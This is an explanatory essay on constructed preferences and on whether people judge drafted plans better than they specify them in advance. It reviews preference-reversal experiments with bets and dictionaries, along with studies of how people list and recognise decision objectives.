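# Constructed preferences and whether people judge plans better than they can specify them

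## Two ways to direct a planner, and what a constructed preference is

A constructed preference is a preference that a person forms while answering a question or looking at options, instead of retrieving it from memory. The idea came from psychological research on judgment and choice, and *The Construction of Preference* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 2006) describes its spread to law, marketing, philosophy, environmental policy and economics. It matters to people who leave planning to someone else, because they have to decide whether to say beforehand what they want or wait and judge the plans they get.

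Suppose an office manager's firm of forty people must leave its building by the end of June. She will have a drafter plan the move, where "drafter" means whoever or whatever writes the plans. The drafter could be a relocation consultant or an AI agent with access to property listings and the staff calendar.

Under *specification*, she states her goals, priorities and limits before any plan exists. She might say that the firm must be out by 30 June, that rent may rise by at most a tenth, and that short commutes matter more than a prestigious address. Under *approval*, she writes little or nothing. The drafter brings her one or more plans, and she, as the approver, accepts, rejects or chooses among them. Most real moves mix the two (a short brief, a draft, complaints, another draft), but each pure form requires different things of her.

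Specification demands *generation*, which means producing items without being shown them. She has to think of everything she wants the move to achieve, say roughly how much each objective counts against the others, and guess where a literal-minded drafter will go wrong. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, imagine a traveller who tells an AI agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington, D.C. The agent picks an itinerary with an extremely long layover, possibly on a nonrefundable ticket. The traveller had always minded long layovers but didn't say so. Ellis and Huang, whose experiment compares written instructions with past choices, also see an advantage in specification, because a written statement can in principle be as precise as its author likes, while a handful of choices usually fits many different preferences.

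Approval requires *recognition*, which means identifying an item as relevant or wanted once it is in front of her. This relies much less on her memory but requires more careful reading, since she must notice what a twelve-page plan contains and what it lacks, and decide whether to believe it.

### A stored ranking, or one built on the spot

On the older view, which is built into economic theories of choice, it matters little which arrangement she picks. A person already has a ranking of all the options she could face, and her choices reveal it. The ranking is complete, meaning that for any options x and y, she prefers x, prefers y, or is indifferent. It is also transitive, meaning that if she prefers x to y and y to z, she prefers x to z. Weber and Johnson, in *Constructing Preferences from Memory*, write that the usual mathematics also assumes that preferences are stable over time, have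 no sudden jumps, and are infinitely precise, so that a given income yields an exact amount of utility.

Such a ranking satisfies *procedure invariance*, the assumption that equivalent ways of asking yield the same ranking of options. *The construction of preference* (Slovic, 1995) compares this to weighing. Two objects come out in the same order whether you compare them on a pan balance or weigh each separately on a sliding scale. If preferences behaved like weights, a manager who picks the canal building over the station building when she sees both would also name a higher top rent for the canal building when asked about each alone. The specification she wrote on Monday would select the plan she approves on Friday, provided she learned nothing in between, and the two arrangements would differ only in effort.

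Experiments have found otherwise, most famously with pairs of bets that people rank one way when choosing between them and the opposite way when pricing them.

Slovic opens his article with a story from Tversky and Thaler about three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." The umpires illustrate three views of preferences. A preference may be like body temperature, which exists whether or not anyone measures it and which people report as best they can, possibly with bias. It may be like the multiplication table, which people simply know. Or people may commonly construct it in the course of answering. If the manager's taste in offices is like her temperature, the drafter should ask several times and average the answers. If it is like the multiplication table, he can ask once. If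 she constructs it while she answers, his question helps shape it, and asking again in the same words may only lead her to construct the same preference again.

Slovic agrees with the third umpire when the options are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes and surgical treatments. He writes that people have no "master list" of preferences to read from in these cases, and he describes some of the things they do instead. The manager might start from the rent on the first listing she saw and adjust from there. She might disregard parking because both buildings have it, ignore a small difference in floor area, and compare the buildings on commuting time because that attribute (a feature on which the options differ) seems most important. If she is still torn, she might count the roof terrace, which she had not thought about before, as another reason to choose the building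 she already leans towards. She ends up with a preference, and may well feel that she had it all along.

Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2006), in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, hold that people build specific preferences from more basic values rather than out of nothing. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1992), in *Valuing Environmental Resources*, similarly argue that people can care a great deal about a wilderness without having a dollar value for it in mind. People have had so much practice buying groceries that a price expresses their values fairly easily. This is harder with cars and homes, and with endangered species the link to money may not exist at all. Hill (2008), in *The Rationality of Preference Construction (and the Irrationality of Rational Choice)*, puts preferences on a continuum, from wanting a drink when thirsty to choosing a career. She says many are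 fixed enough for practical purposes, such as most people's strong preference for staying out of jail. She also denies that construction is a defect, because keeping a complete ranking of everything would take a lot of thought for little benefit. It therefore makes sense to settle a preference when a choice requires it.

Weber and Johnson propose that people decide by searching their memory for the merits and drawbacks of each option, one query at a time. Earlier answers interfere with later ones, so the order of the queries affects the result. People tend to look for merits first when they have to pick an option and for drawbacks first when they have to reject one. On this account, asking which of two plans to go with can lead to a different choice than asking which to drop.

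Simonson, in *Will I Like A "Medium" Pillow?*, grants that construction often plays an important part, but argues that much of the evidence for it shows only that people are bad at judging absolute values and trade-offs, and so rely on whatever comparison is available. The manager may not know whether 600 square metres is a lot, but she can see that it is more than 500. He thinks people also have more stable, inherent likes and dislikes, which count most once they experience the thing itself. If the manager reads about an open-plan floor in April and first works on it in July, then on his view her inherent likes and dislikes would count most in July. A reply, *Preference construction and preference stability*, objects that "inherent" is an unclear notion, that construction can affect the experience as well as the forecast, and that stable preferences are compatible with construction.

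The reply seems right about compatibility. The manager may have disliked noise all her life and still have to work out which of three fairly noisy floors she prefers. But whichever side is right, Simonson's diagnosis raises a problem for approval. If people judge mainly by comparison, the option set (all the options in front of her when she chooses) helps her judge but can also steer her choice.

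### The argument for approval and the argument against it

The case for letting her judge drafts is short.

1. People cannot state in advance everything they want from a plan.
2. They can tell whether a plan has what they want when they see it.
3. So they should let someone else do the drafting, and judge the drafts.

Premise 1 is an old observation. Benjamin Franklin wrote in 1772 that difficult cases are difficult mainly because we never have all the reasons for and against in mind at the same time. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, quote him and suggest that people may also be unable to list all their objectives, even when they know the subject and have values that bear on it. In their studies, people list objectives from memory and then tick the relevant ones on a prepared list. Premise 2 is appealing because people tick items they hadn't listed. For example,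 the manager forgets to mention a room for confidential interviews but readily agrees that it is needed after seeing it on a checklist.

That isn't enough to support the conclusion, though, because a plan, unlike a checklist, mostly doesn't name objectives. It gives an address, a floor layout, a removal date and a price. If the drafter and the approver both forgot about confidential interviews, nothing in the plan will remind the approver. Gregory and colleagues warn that "what is out of sight may be out of mind" when people have to value a wetland or cleaner air without a list of the dimensions that matter, and someone approving a plan is in much the same position.

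The words "when they see it" also imply that "it" existed before they saw it. The argument against approval starts from this point.

1. Where people construct their preferences, what they like in a plan depends partly on what else they see and on how someone describes it.
2. The drafter chooses what they see and writes the description.
3. So the drafter helps to produce the approval, and the approval is weaker evidence that the plan suits them than it appears to be.

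Much of this is already in *Knowing What You Want* (1988), a chapter by Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein that first appeared in 1980. They describe an "article of faith" among researchers that people have reasonably well-defined values and that careful questioning brings them out unaltered. But when people do not know what they want, the way they are asked can confuse them, hint at a correct answer, or make their views look clearer and more extreme than they are. False clarity is probably the most troublesome of these effects when someone approves a plan, because a signature looks the same whether the preference behind it is firm or weak.

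A drafter can influence the manager's choice without being dishonest. Fischhoff and colleagues describe people as looking for cues in a world that "might be indifferent, helpful, or manipulative". A consultant who shows three buildings because only three had photographs is indifferent, while one who adds an overpriced fourth to make the third look cheap is manipulative. The manager sees a set of buildings in both cases and can't easily tell whether she is being manipulated. Researchers have measured how far such decoys, along with anchors and defaults, shift what people choose.

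This problem already arises in informed consent, where the physician informs and advises and the patient decides. The arrangement is meant to protect the patient's autonomy. Slovic reports the philosopher Douglas MacLean's argument that this usual rationale fails if patients construct their preferences while physicians inform them, frame the options and ask for an answer. In MacLean's view, the physician is then helping to make the preference, and ought to do so consciously and without dominating the patient. He has no simple rule for how to do this, but says it takes more back-and-forth than the normal consent conversation.

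Gregory and colleagues draw a more hopeful conclusion. They say that people who elicit values should think of themselves as architects who help to build a defensible expression of value, rather than as archaeologists who uncover one. *Measuring Constructed Preferences* (Payne, Bettman and Schkade, 1999) extends the metaphor by proposing a "building code", guidelines for avoiding common faults in construction. A drafter could follow such a code, but he would first have to admit that he is building an expression of value.

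Recent papers on AI raise the same worry. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that AI systems help form the preferences their designers want them to satisfy. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) applies Slovic's idea to the people who compare AI outputs for training.

On its own, this problem damages approval less than it might seem, because it affects specification too. If the manager fills in the consultant's questionnaire, the headings he chose act as cues. If she starts from a blank page, the cues come from her own memory, and perhaps from that morning's traffic. Comparing the two methods therefore requires evidence about who supplies the cues and how strongly they act. Some preferences will hold against any cue. For example, the manager won't approve a plan that leaves forty people on the pavement on 1 July, whatever alternatives she is shown.

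### Three abilities inside "judging a plan"

Both arguments use "judging a plan" as if it named a single skill. It covers at least three.

She may be able to recognise a relevant objective when she hears it. For example, when someone mentions step-free access, she knows at once that it matters. She only has to answer yes or no about one item, without comparing it with others.

Ranking options by her own wants is harder for the manager, because she has to decide, for example, whether taking ten minutes off the average commute is worth losing the second meeting room. Gregory and colleagues disagree with economists who trust people's valuation of a whole good but not their valuations of its parts. They argue that people facing complex options simplify, typically without noticing, and use fewer cues than they say they do. They cite the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who recommended having people judge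 the parts, combining the answers, and trusting the result over a judgment of the whole. This counts against approval, since approving a complete plan means judging the whole. The objection may be weaker for offices than for wetlands, because offices have market rents and the manager has probably dealt with a landlord before.

The plan also includes factual claims that could be wrong: that the lift will take the server cabinets, that the landlord allows early access, and that the internet line needs two weeks. Whether these are true doesn't depend on what she wants, and research on constructed preferences has little to offer on whether she will catch a false one. To do that, she needs knowledge, time and somebody to call. Some procedures deliberately leave checking the facts to other people. *Eliciting public values for complex policy decisions* describes two forums on long-term energy policy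 in West Germany, in which members of the public supplied the values and experts the factual assessments.

Evidence that someone has one of these abilities is not evidence that they have another. A woman who ticks twelve objectives on a list has not shown whether she can trade them off. She might rank buildings the same way however she is asked, and still sign a plan with an impossible removal date. A surveyor might see that the date is impossible without knowing which building the woman would prefer.

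The available research covers ranking more than recognising objectives or detecting flaws. The work on ranking includes studies of bets, of decoys and defaults, and of how stated priorities compare with those that researchers infer from choices. Studies of recognition compare the goals people list with those they recognise. Recognition and ranking are hard to separate when software users try out a prototype or when people compare AI outputs for training, and these tasks may also involve spotting errors. Research on how people review AI agents' plans examines the detection of flaws most directly, and is the newest of these lines of work.

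## Bets whose ranking changes with the form of the question

Psychologists who study how people rank options have often used bets because a bet is simple, just a short list of sums of money and their probabilities. People can choose between two bets without having to recall a forgotten objective or look up missing facts. If equivalent ways of asking produce the same ranking for any kind of option, they should do so for bets.

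Take these two:

- The safe bet gives a 35/36 chance of winning $4 and a 1/36 chance of losing $1.
- The risky bet gives an 11/36 chance of winning $16 and a 25/36 chance of losing $1.50.

A bet's expected value is the average amount it would pay per play over a great many plays. To find it, multiply each outcome by its probability and add up the results:

- Safe bet: (35 × $4 − 1 × $1) ÷ 36 = $139 ÷ 36, or about $3.86.
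- Risky bet: (11 × $16 − 25 × $1.50) ÷ 36 = $138.50 ÷ 36, or about $3.85.

The averages are about a cent apart, so it is reasonable to prefer either bet. But someone who would rather play the safe bet should not put a higher price on the risky one. The price is supposed to express what a bet is worth to her, and by choosing the safe bet she has indicated that it is worth more.

People often do this. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) reported three experiments on it in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*. The third included this same pair, with the amounts in points (400 and 100 against 1,600 and 150) instead of dollars. In each experiment, people first chose between the bets in a series of pairs and later priced each bet separately.

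The first and largest experiment had 173 male undergraduates and imaginary stakes, and one of its pairs was nearly identical to the one above. After choosing, the students did about an hour of other work. They then imagined owning a ticket to play each bet and named the lowest price they would sell it for. Of the 173 students, 127 reversed their preference in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet, pricing the risky one higher. The opposite reversal, choosing the risky bet and pricing the safe one higher, was rare, and 144 students never made it.

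The percentages in this table follow from the proportions that Lichtenstein and Slovic published for each experiment.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 173 | 66 | 14 |
| Price they named | lowest selling price | highest buying price | lowest selling price |
| Stakes | imaginary | imaginary | real |
| After choosing the safe bet, priced the risky one higher | 83% | 51% | 56% |
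| After choosing the risky bet, priced the safe one higher | 6% | 27% | 11% |

The third experiment tried to give the students every chance to be consistent. The experimenter saw them one at a time, explained at length why it was in their interest to name an honest price, and let them play the bets on a roulette wheel for money. The students made every choice and set every price three times. Before the last round, he reminded them of their earlier answers and invited them to reconsider. Even so, 11 of the 14 reversed at least once.

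### Indifference, carelessness and a money pump

The students seem to have cared which bet they got, rather than answering at random, even when they reversed. In the first experiment they also rated how strongly they preferred each bet they chose, from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong). When they chose the safe bet, the average rating was 3.10 if they went on to reverse and 3.06 if they stayed consistent.

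Lichtenstein and Slovic also worked out whether random slips could produce the pattern. Suppose that each answer reflects a single true preference, which favours the safe bet with probability p, and that people sometimes slip when choosing and sometimes slip when pricing. Let a be the share of cases in which the safe bet wins both ways, d the share in which the risky bet wins both ways, b the share in which people choose the safe bet but price the risky one higher, and c the share with the opposite reversal. Then, whatever the rates of slips,

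p(1 − p) = (ad − bc) ÷ ((a + d) − (b + c)).

In the first experiment a was 0.085, b was 0.425, c was 0.031 and d was 0.459, so the right-hand side comes to about 0.29. But p(1 − p) cannot exceed 0.25, its value when p is one half, so no true preference fits those numbers, however often people make errors. The other two experiments also gave impossible values.

Lichtenstein and Slovic made available a transcript of one of the interviews held afterwards, in which a student discusses the pair of bets at the top of this section. He had chosen the safe bet all three times, but he priced it at 400 points, the most it could pay, and the risky bet at 550. Lichtenstein then took him through a "money pump". He would pay 550 points for the risky bet, swap it for the safe bet because he liked that better, and sell the safe bet back for 401. He would then own neither bet, as at the start, and be 149 points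 poorer.

He saw the inconsistency immediately and tried to resolve it. He could lower his price for the risky bet to 399, but he said that would be "just to make myself look rational", because he wouldn't really sell it for so little. He could switch his choice to the risky bet, but he would be less happy playing it. He still hadn't resolved the inconsistency when the interview ended.

Of the 11 students interviewed, six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three changed one after hearing about the money pump, and two refused to change anything. It's hard to tell whether the nine who changed had found out what they preferred or only what the interviewer wanted them to say, because she had become more and more insistent.

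### Economists try to make the effect go away

In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, the economists Grether and Plott (1979) set out to discredit the finding as it applied to economics. They suspected that students with nothing at stake might not bother to think, or that participants might be indifferent between the bets, misunderstand the pricing task, or expect psychologists to be tricking them. So Grether and Plott paid one group a flat fee, let another play for real money, and allowed people to say they did not care which bet they got. The reversals persisted. They were more common among the people playing for money, which is the opposite of what we would expect if reversals came from having nothing at stake. Collins and James (2015) describe the effect as robust to these changes in method.

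*Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1973) had already reported reversals outside the laboratory, among patrons of a Las Vegas casino who staked their own money. The patrons also reversed their preferences, on bets with negative expected values as well as positive ones. They gambled by choice, so unfamiliarity with betting can't be the whole explanation.

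The experimenters designed their pairs of bets to elicit reversals. The two bets in each pair had nearly equal expected values, but one had better odds and the other had a bigger prize. We can therefore learn a good deal from the results about close choices between options with different strengths, but much less about choices between a good plan and a terrible one.

### Why a price question favours the bigger prize

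Slovic's 1995 account of how people build preferences from starting points and adjustments draws heavily on these bets. In the 1971 paper's explanation, someone pricing an attractive bet starts from the amount she could win. For the risky bet, she starts at $16 and adjusts down for the poor odds and the possible loss, but the adjustment is rough and usually too small. For the safe bet, she starts at $4, which needs hardly any adjustment, so there is little room for error. When she chooses between the two bets, she has no such starting point. She can compare odds with odds and prize with prize, and the near-certainty of winning counts for more.

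Some of the students described their own reasoning this way. One said he had looked at the chances, 7 against 29, when choosing, but at the points when pricing. The prices in the first experiment also fit this explanation. Selling prices averaged $3.56 above expected value for risky bets and 7 cents below it for safe bets.

The second experiment, with 49 varied pairs of bets, separates choosing from pricing more clearly. People priced the risky bet higher more often when its prize was larger relative to the safe bet's (a correlation of 0.55), but this ratio had practically no relation to which bet they chose (−0.03). The amounts people could lose strongly affected their choices but not their prices. Odds varied too little across the pairs to show a separate effect, so the idea that choosing draws attention to probability rests more on the same researchers' earlier work, in which choices followed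 the odds and prices followed the payoffs.

Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman, in *The causes of preference reversal*, later generalised the account into a principle they call scale compatibility, which says that payoffs weigh more heavily in pricing than in choice because payoffs and prices are both in money. They also found that the main cause of reversals is mispricing rather than circular preferences, and in particular that people overprice bets with a small chance of a large prize. If someone's preferences were circular, she would truly take the safe bet over the risky one, the risky one over $5, and $5 over the safe one. If she has mispriced the risky bet, she prices it above $5 but would take the $5 if offered a choice between them.

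If this carries over to offices, a manager will give more weight to a building's other financial terms, such as a service charge or a rent-free period, when a relocation consultant asks for the highest rent she would pay for each building than when he asks which building she wants. She might answer both questions carefully and still rank the buildings in two different orders.

### One dictionary, or two side by side

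In the bet experiments, the question changed from choosing to pricing. The ranking can also flip when the question stays the same, if people see the options one at a time instead of together. This second result is more worrying for anyone who approves plans.

In *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, Hsee (1996) asked 116 students to imagine that they were music majors looking for a second-hand music dictionary, and to say how much they would pay. Dictionary A had 10,000 entries and was like new. Dictionary B had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Some students saw both (joint evaluation), and others saw only one, without knowing about the other (separate evaluation). According to the online essay collection Read the Sequences, students who saw both would pay an average of $27 for B and $19 for A, while those who saw only one would pay an average of $20 for B and $24 for A.

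The difference between the two groups who each saw only one dictionary could have been due to chance (p = 0.1), but the shift in judgments between seeing one dictionary and seeing both was very unlikely to be (p < 0.001).

Hsee's explanation is that some attributes are hard to evaluate alone. Hardly anyone knows whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but everyone knows that a torn cover is bad. So a person looking at one dictionary judges it by its cover, while a person looking at two can see that one has twice as many entries. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) reports the same reversal in a second experiment, which asked students what salaries they would offer two programmers, one with more experience in an obscure programming language and one with better grades. When students judged the two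 side by side, they offered the experienced programmer $33,200 and the other $31,200. When students judged each programmer alone, they offered the experienced one $26,800 and the one with better grades $32,700.

If the explanation is right, the reversal should disappear once people can interpret the difficult number. Hsee tested this with 202 students and two CD players. One had less distortion and held 5 discs, and the other had more distortion and held 20. Hsee told all the students that a lower distortion figure meant better sound, and also told half of them the best and worst figures on the market.

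| What students knew about distortion | How they saw the players | Better sound, 5 discs | Worse sound, 20 discs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower is better | together | $228 | $204 |
| Lower is better | alone | $212 | $256 |
| Also the best and worst on the market | together | $222 | $186 |
| Also the best and worst on the market | alone | $222 | $177 |

When students knew the range, those who saw one player gave almost the same prices as those who saw both. This is encouraging because it suggests a simple remedy. It also fits Simonson's view that many apparently constructed preferences come from people's difficulty in judging absolute values.

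Recent replications support the finding about options judged separately but are less clear about options judged together. Hsee (1998) found that people judged a dinnerware set of 24 intact pieces more favourably than one with 31 intact pieces (including the same 24) and a few broken ones, but only when they saw the sets separately. *"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better"* (2023) is a close replication of that article, described in its subtitle as "mostly successful". The replicators summarised it in a SIPS conference talk, *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (2025). With 403 participants, the preference for the lesser option appeared in all three studies they mention. The effect sizes were 0.99, 0.32 and 0.76 standard deviations, compared with 0.70, 0.74 and 0.97 in the originals. They found weaker support for the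 seemingly obvious claim that people prefer the better option when they see both.

### What happens when the manager sees one plan

Suppose the canal building has excellent ventilation and shabby carpets, and the station building has mediocre ventilation and new carpets. The plans give ventilation in litres of air per second per person, and the manager doesn't know what a good figure would be. If the consultant brings her only the station plan, she approves it. If he brings only the canal plan, she notices the carpets and sends him to find something better. If he brings both, she sees that the canal building has nearly twice as much fresh air as the other, and chooses it.

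This goes a little beyond the experiments, which compared prices given by different groups and did not study one person's yes-or-no answers. But if she approves whatever seems good enough, the same mechanism should operate. Her approval of the station plan would be sincere, but it would not show that she prefers it to the canal plan.

In practice the manager would seldom see a plan in complete isolation. Hsee and colleagues describe joint and separate evaluation as two ends of a continuum, since a person who looks at houses one after another remembers the earlier ones. The manager at least knows her present office. That helps her judge floor area and commuting time, which she experiences every day, but probably not ventilation figures.

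The drafter usually decides how many plans the manager sees. Hsee advises manufacturers to advertise a product next to its rival if it is better on an attribute that is hard to evaluate, and alone if it is better on an easy one. A consultant who wants to get rid of the station building could follow the same advice. A more helpful consultant could print the usual range beside each unfamiliar number, although the manager would have to trust his ranges.

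Comparing two plans may not always lead to a better judgment than considering one alone. Marginal Revolution's *On Preferring A to B, while also preferring B to A* (2018) discusses when each approach is better, using examples collected by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. In one, a candidate for Congress would create 5,000 jobs but has a misdemeanour conviction, and another would create 1,000 jobs and has a clean record. People tend to favour the first when they compare the two and the second when they judge each alone. Comparison seems to help with the dictionaries, because the entries matter more than the cover to anyone who means to use the book. It's less clear that a conviction should matter less when people can see that the other candidate would create fewer jobs.

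Comparison can also exaggerate differences. The manager chooses between two buildings but will work in only one, and after a month she may never think about the other's extra 40 square metres. Anvari, Olsen and colleagues repeated two experiments on this idea in *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*. FORRT's atlas of replications lists the outcome as mixed in its entry *Distinction Bias*. The original finding held up in the first experiment. People who compared selling 80 copies of a book with selling 160 expected the difference to affect their happiness more than separate judgments of each outcome implied. They did not make this mistake about differences in kind. So a side-by-side table of plans may mislead most in the rows where the plans differ only in amount.

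### Whether practice brings out a stable preference

Plott, who had failed with Grether to get rid of the reversals, later offered the main reply to the idea that people construct their preferences. His discovered preference hypothesis holds that people have stable preferences but need practice, feedback and a reason to care to find out what they are. In his view, people's first answers to an unfamiliar question are impulsive, so a laboratory reversal is a beginner's mistake that shows little about what an experienced person wants.

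Some evidence from repeated markets supports him. In *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, Cox and Grether (1996) had people price bets in repeated auctions, which made reversals less frequent, according to Collins and James. In another auction experiment, people's opening prices conflicted with their choices in the usual way, but the conflicts were significantly smaller in dollars by the closing prices. Grether also co-wrote the 1979 paper, which found that money alone did not remove the effect.

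Results from some other experiments with repetition and feedback are harder to interpret. Reversals continued but became symmetrical, so that people were about as likely to overprice the safe bet as the risky one. Plott could reasonably claim this as partial support, since people were no longer systematically drawn to the big prize and the remaining reversals may be ordinary error. But this doesn't make an approver much easier to serve, because she still contradicts herself, though less predictably.

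The more serious objection is that prices may settle for another reason. The economists Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden have suggested that people in repeated auctions may move their prices towards the market prices they observe. Someone who sees the risky bet sell for $4 several times may start to think it is worth about $4. Her price becomes stable, and it may even match her choice, but she got it from the other bidders. So we can't conclude from stable prices alone that people have discovered preferences they already had.

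A little practice doesn't seem to reduce reversals much. In the third of the 1971 experiments, the students first did several practice rounds of pricing, each of which ended with the bet being sold or played. In the rounds that counted, they priced each bet three times, with reminders, and most of them still reversed.

The manager will get even less practice than those students, because a firm moves perhaps once in ten years. She learns what the canal building is like in February only after signing the lease, and she never learns what the station building would have been like. No market sets a price on her mixture of commutes, meeting rooms and quiet. If the staff turn out to be unhappy, the cause could be the building, the move or a bad quarter. In a laboratory auction, people get the same bet again within minutes and learn what happened. The nearest thing in delegated planning is probably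 a small recurring task, such as approving the flights that an assistant books every week, and Plott's hypothesis could well apply there.

The inherent likes and dislikes that Simonson describes can also produce stable preferences, but without practice. In his 2008 article, he argues that they may lie dormant until the right option appears. A person may have no opinion about a feature she has never come across, and so be unable to ask for it, yet like it as soon as she sees it. On his view, the object brings out a liking she already had, and the context of the choice has little to do with it. The manager might never write "a courtyard" in a brief, yet know she wants one when she walks into a building that has one.

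If he is right, this favours approval over specification, since people cannot put a want in a brief before it has surfaced. His claim is hard to test, though. Her enthusiasm for the courtyard would look much the same if she had formed it on the spot because the previous two buildings were gloomy. One check is to show her the courtyard again among brighter buildings and see whether she still likes it. A dormant preference also does her no good unless a drafter happens to show her the right building, which he has no particular reason to do if she could not ask for it.

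## Listing objectives from memory and recognising them on a list

The courtyard is an unusual case, because the manager had never thought about courtyards. Most of what people leave out of a brief is probably more ordinary, such as parking, noise, or somewhere to hold a private conversation. Bond and colleagues measured how many of their objectives business students leave out when listing them for an important decision.

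### Three studies of business students

All three studies followed the same steps:

1. The students wrote down every objective that mattered to them.
2. They read a master list of about 30 possible objectives and ticked the ones that mattered to them.
3. They matched what they had written in step 1 to the items they had ticked.
4. They ranked or rated the ticked objectives by importance.

A ticked item counted as self-generated if it matched something the student had written, and as recognised if it didn't. The students did the matching themselves, so the researchers didn't have to guess what anyone meant. One broad written objective could match several items on the list.

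In the first study, MBA students imagined choosing an MBA programme again. They had all made this decision recently, so they should have known what mattered in it. The average student wrote down 7.4 objectives and then ticked 13.6 of the 28 on the master list. Of the ticked objectives, the student had already written down 6.0 and recognised the other 7.6 only on seeing the list.

These students ranked their top ten straight after the matching, when they could still see which objectives they had thought of themselves. That might have led them to favour those objectives. So in the second study, executive MBA students picked a top ten in class and ranked it by email about a week later.

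The third study dealt with two other worries, that the students had already made their decision and that they were in a hurry. Its participants were still choosing a summer internship and had a week to think. They got a reminder partway through, along with encouragement to ask other people.

| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | MBA programme, already chosen | MBA programme, already chosen | internship, still open |
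| Students analysed | 62 | 70 | 28 |
| Objectives ticked | 13.6 | 14.3 | 14.8 |
| Self-generated | 6.0 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| Only recognised | 7.6 | 7.7 | 7.9 |
| Missed their most important objective | 10% | 35% | no ranking |
| Missed at least one of their top five | 71% | 79% | no ranking |

The objectives they missed were nearly as important to them as the ones they listed. In the second study, where 1 was the most important rank, recognised objectives in the top ten had an average rank of 5.8, against 5.1 for self-generated ones. In the third, students rated recognised objectives 6.8 out of 9 and self-generated ones 7.4. Both differences were statistically reliable, so people tend to think of the more important objectives first, but the tendency is weak.

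Laziness doesn't seem to explain the omissions. If some students had stopped writing early, those with the shortest lists should have recognised the most new items, but Bond and colleagues found no such relationship.

The exact counts are less certain because they depend on how students matched their own objectives to the master lists. Some matched generously, including one who paired a wish for multicultural and multidisciplinary coworkers with "provides opportunities to interact with senior managers", which hides an omission. But the master lists could also inflate the number of omissions. The internship list had separate entries for enhancing a résumé, becoming more attractive to full-time employers, working at a respected company and taking pride in a prestigious internship. A student who wrote "good for my career" and matched it to one of these would appear to have missed the other three.

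Decision analysts distinguish fundamental objectives, which people want for their own sake in a given decision, from means objectives, which help achieve something else. The three studies counted both kinds together. For someone who delegates planning, forgetting a fundamental objective is worse than forgetting a means objective. If the office manager writes that staff must be able to talk in confidence, a competent drafter can work out that the firm needs a room with solid walls, but he can't infer this if she forgets to mention confidentiality.

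### Twelve executives at Seagate

The paper also describes a case from business. In 1995 one of its three authors, the decision analyst Ralph Keeney, began working with Seagate Software, which the disc-drive manufacturer Seagate Technology had formed from about a dozen firms it had bought. He interviewed 12 executives for about an hour each, first asking what they wanted for the new company and then prompting them with questions about customers, shareholders, society and their own careers. Afterwards he sent each of them a written list to correct and extend.

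Together the executives named 39 specific objectives. The average executive named 14 of them, or 36%, and only one named more than half. When Keeney presented the combined list, the group agreed that it represented what the company wanted to achieve.

The executives had more time, more help and more at stake than the students, yet their individual lists were no more complete. But the comparison is loose. A list pooled from 12 people is bound to be longer than most of their individual lists. The executives also endorsed the pooled list as a group, and some may have kept reservations to themselves because the chief executive was in the meeting. One of them, for example, might have privately thought that "be a good corporate citizen" was not one of his objectives.

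### Why a list helps, and when recognition fails

A follow-up paper, *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2010), explains the omissions using research on memory. People tend to recall things in clusters of related items, so one objective brings up others like it, but moving to a different cluster takes effort. Recall also improves when people see something related to the item they need. The manager who starts with rent will easily think of the deposit and the service charge, but is unlikely to get from there to confidential interviews. If a checklist mentions them, she only has to decide whether they matter.

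The reasons people give for missing objectives fit this account. Bond and colleagues had students list their objectives for buying a poster, then tick any others on a master list and say why they had missed them. Of the 78 who gave usable answers, about half said they had thought too narrowly, including one who reported having "closed my mind around only a few things". About a third said they had not thought hard enough.

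The researchers also returned to the 2008 data and sorted each master list into four categories. Students in the first study had generated an average of 2.60 objectives in their best category and 0.58 in their worst, compared with the 1.84 and 1.36 expected if categories made no difference. This gap suggests that students thought narrowly, but it exaggerates how narrowly, because the researchers ranked each student's categories by how many objectives she had generated in them. Her best category would tend to beat the expected figure even if she had thought of objectives at random.

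Recognition isn't always easier than recall. In a 1973 experiment, the psychologists Endel Tulving and Donald Thomson had people study word pairs such as "whisky" and "water" and remember the second word. Later, people wrote down the words that new prompts such as "lake" brought to mind, which often included words they had studied. They recognised only 24% of these studied words when asked to pick them out from what they had written. When they saw the original partners, such as "whisky", they recalled 63% of the studied words. They had stored "water" as something that goes with whisky, and didn't connect it with the water in a lake.

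In a later experiment with names, the same kind of failure occurred for common names such as Cooper, but almost never (1.4%) for distinctive ones such as Kierkegaard. This suggests that the wording of a checklist matters. When the manager thinks about the lease, she might remember that she wants "flexibility", meaning the right to give up a floor if the firm shrinks. If she sees "flexibility" on a checklist between "natural light" and "furniture", she may take it to mean movable desks and leave it unticked. The wording "can give up space early" would be harder to misread.

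### Whether the list uncovers objectives or creates them

In a memory experiment, the researchers know which words people studied, so they can tell a correct recognition from a false one. Nobody has a record of the objectives a student already held. When she ticks "helps me make good networking contacts", she may have wanted contacts all along and forgotten to write that down. Or she may have adopted the objective when she read it, because it sounded sensible. In that case it is a constructed preference, shaped partly by whoever wrote the list.

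In the third study of 2008, the students rated their objectives by email about five days after ticking them, and the researchers added two controls to everyone's form. One was a "bogus" objective, "allows me to mentor other employees", which was not on the master list and which no student had mentioned. Its average rating was 2.9 out of 9. The other was a baseline, "helps me improve my communication skills", which was on the master list but which only five students had ticked. It averaged 4.7, while recognised objectives averaged 6.8.

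These ratings rule out the simplest version of the rival explanation, that students will call anything important if a researcher shows it to them. They also show that the students were paying attention. Bond and colleagues add that the students were anonymous, so they had little reason to tick extra items to look thorough.

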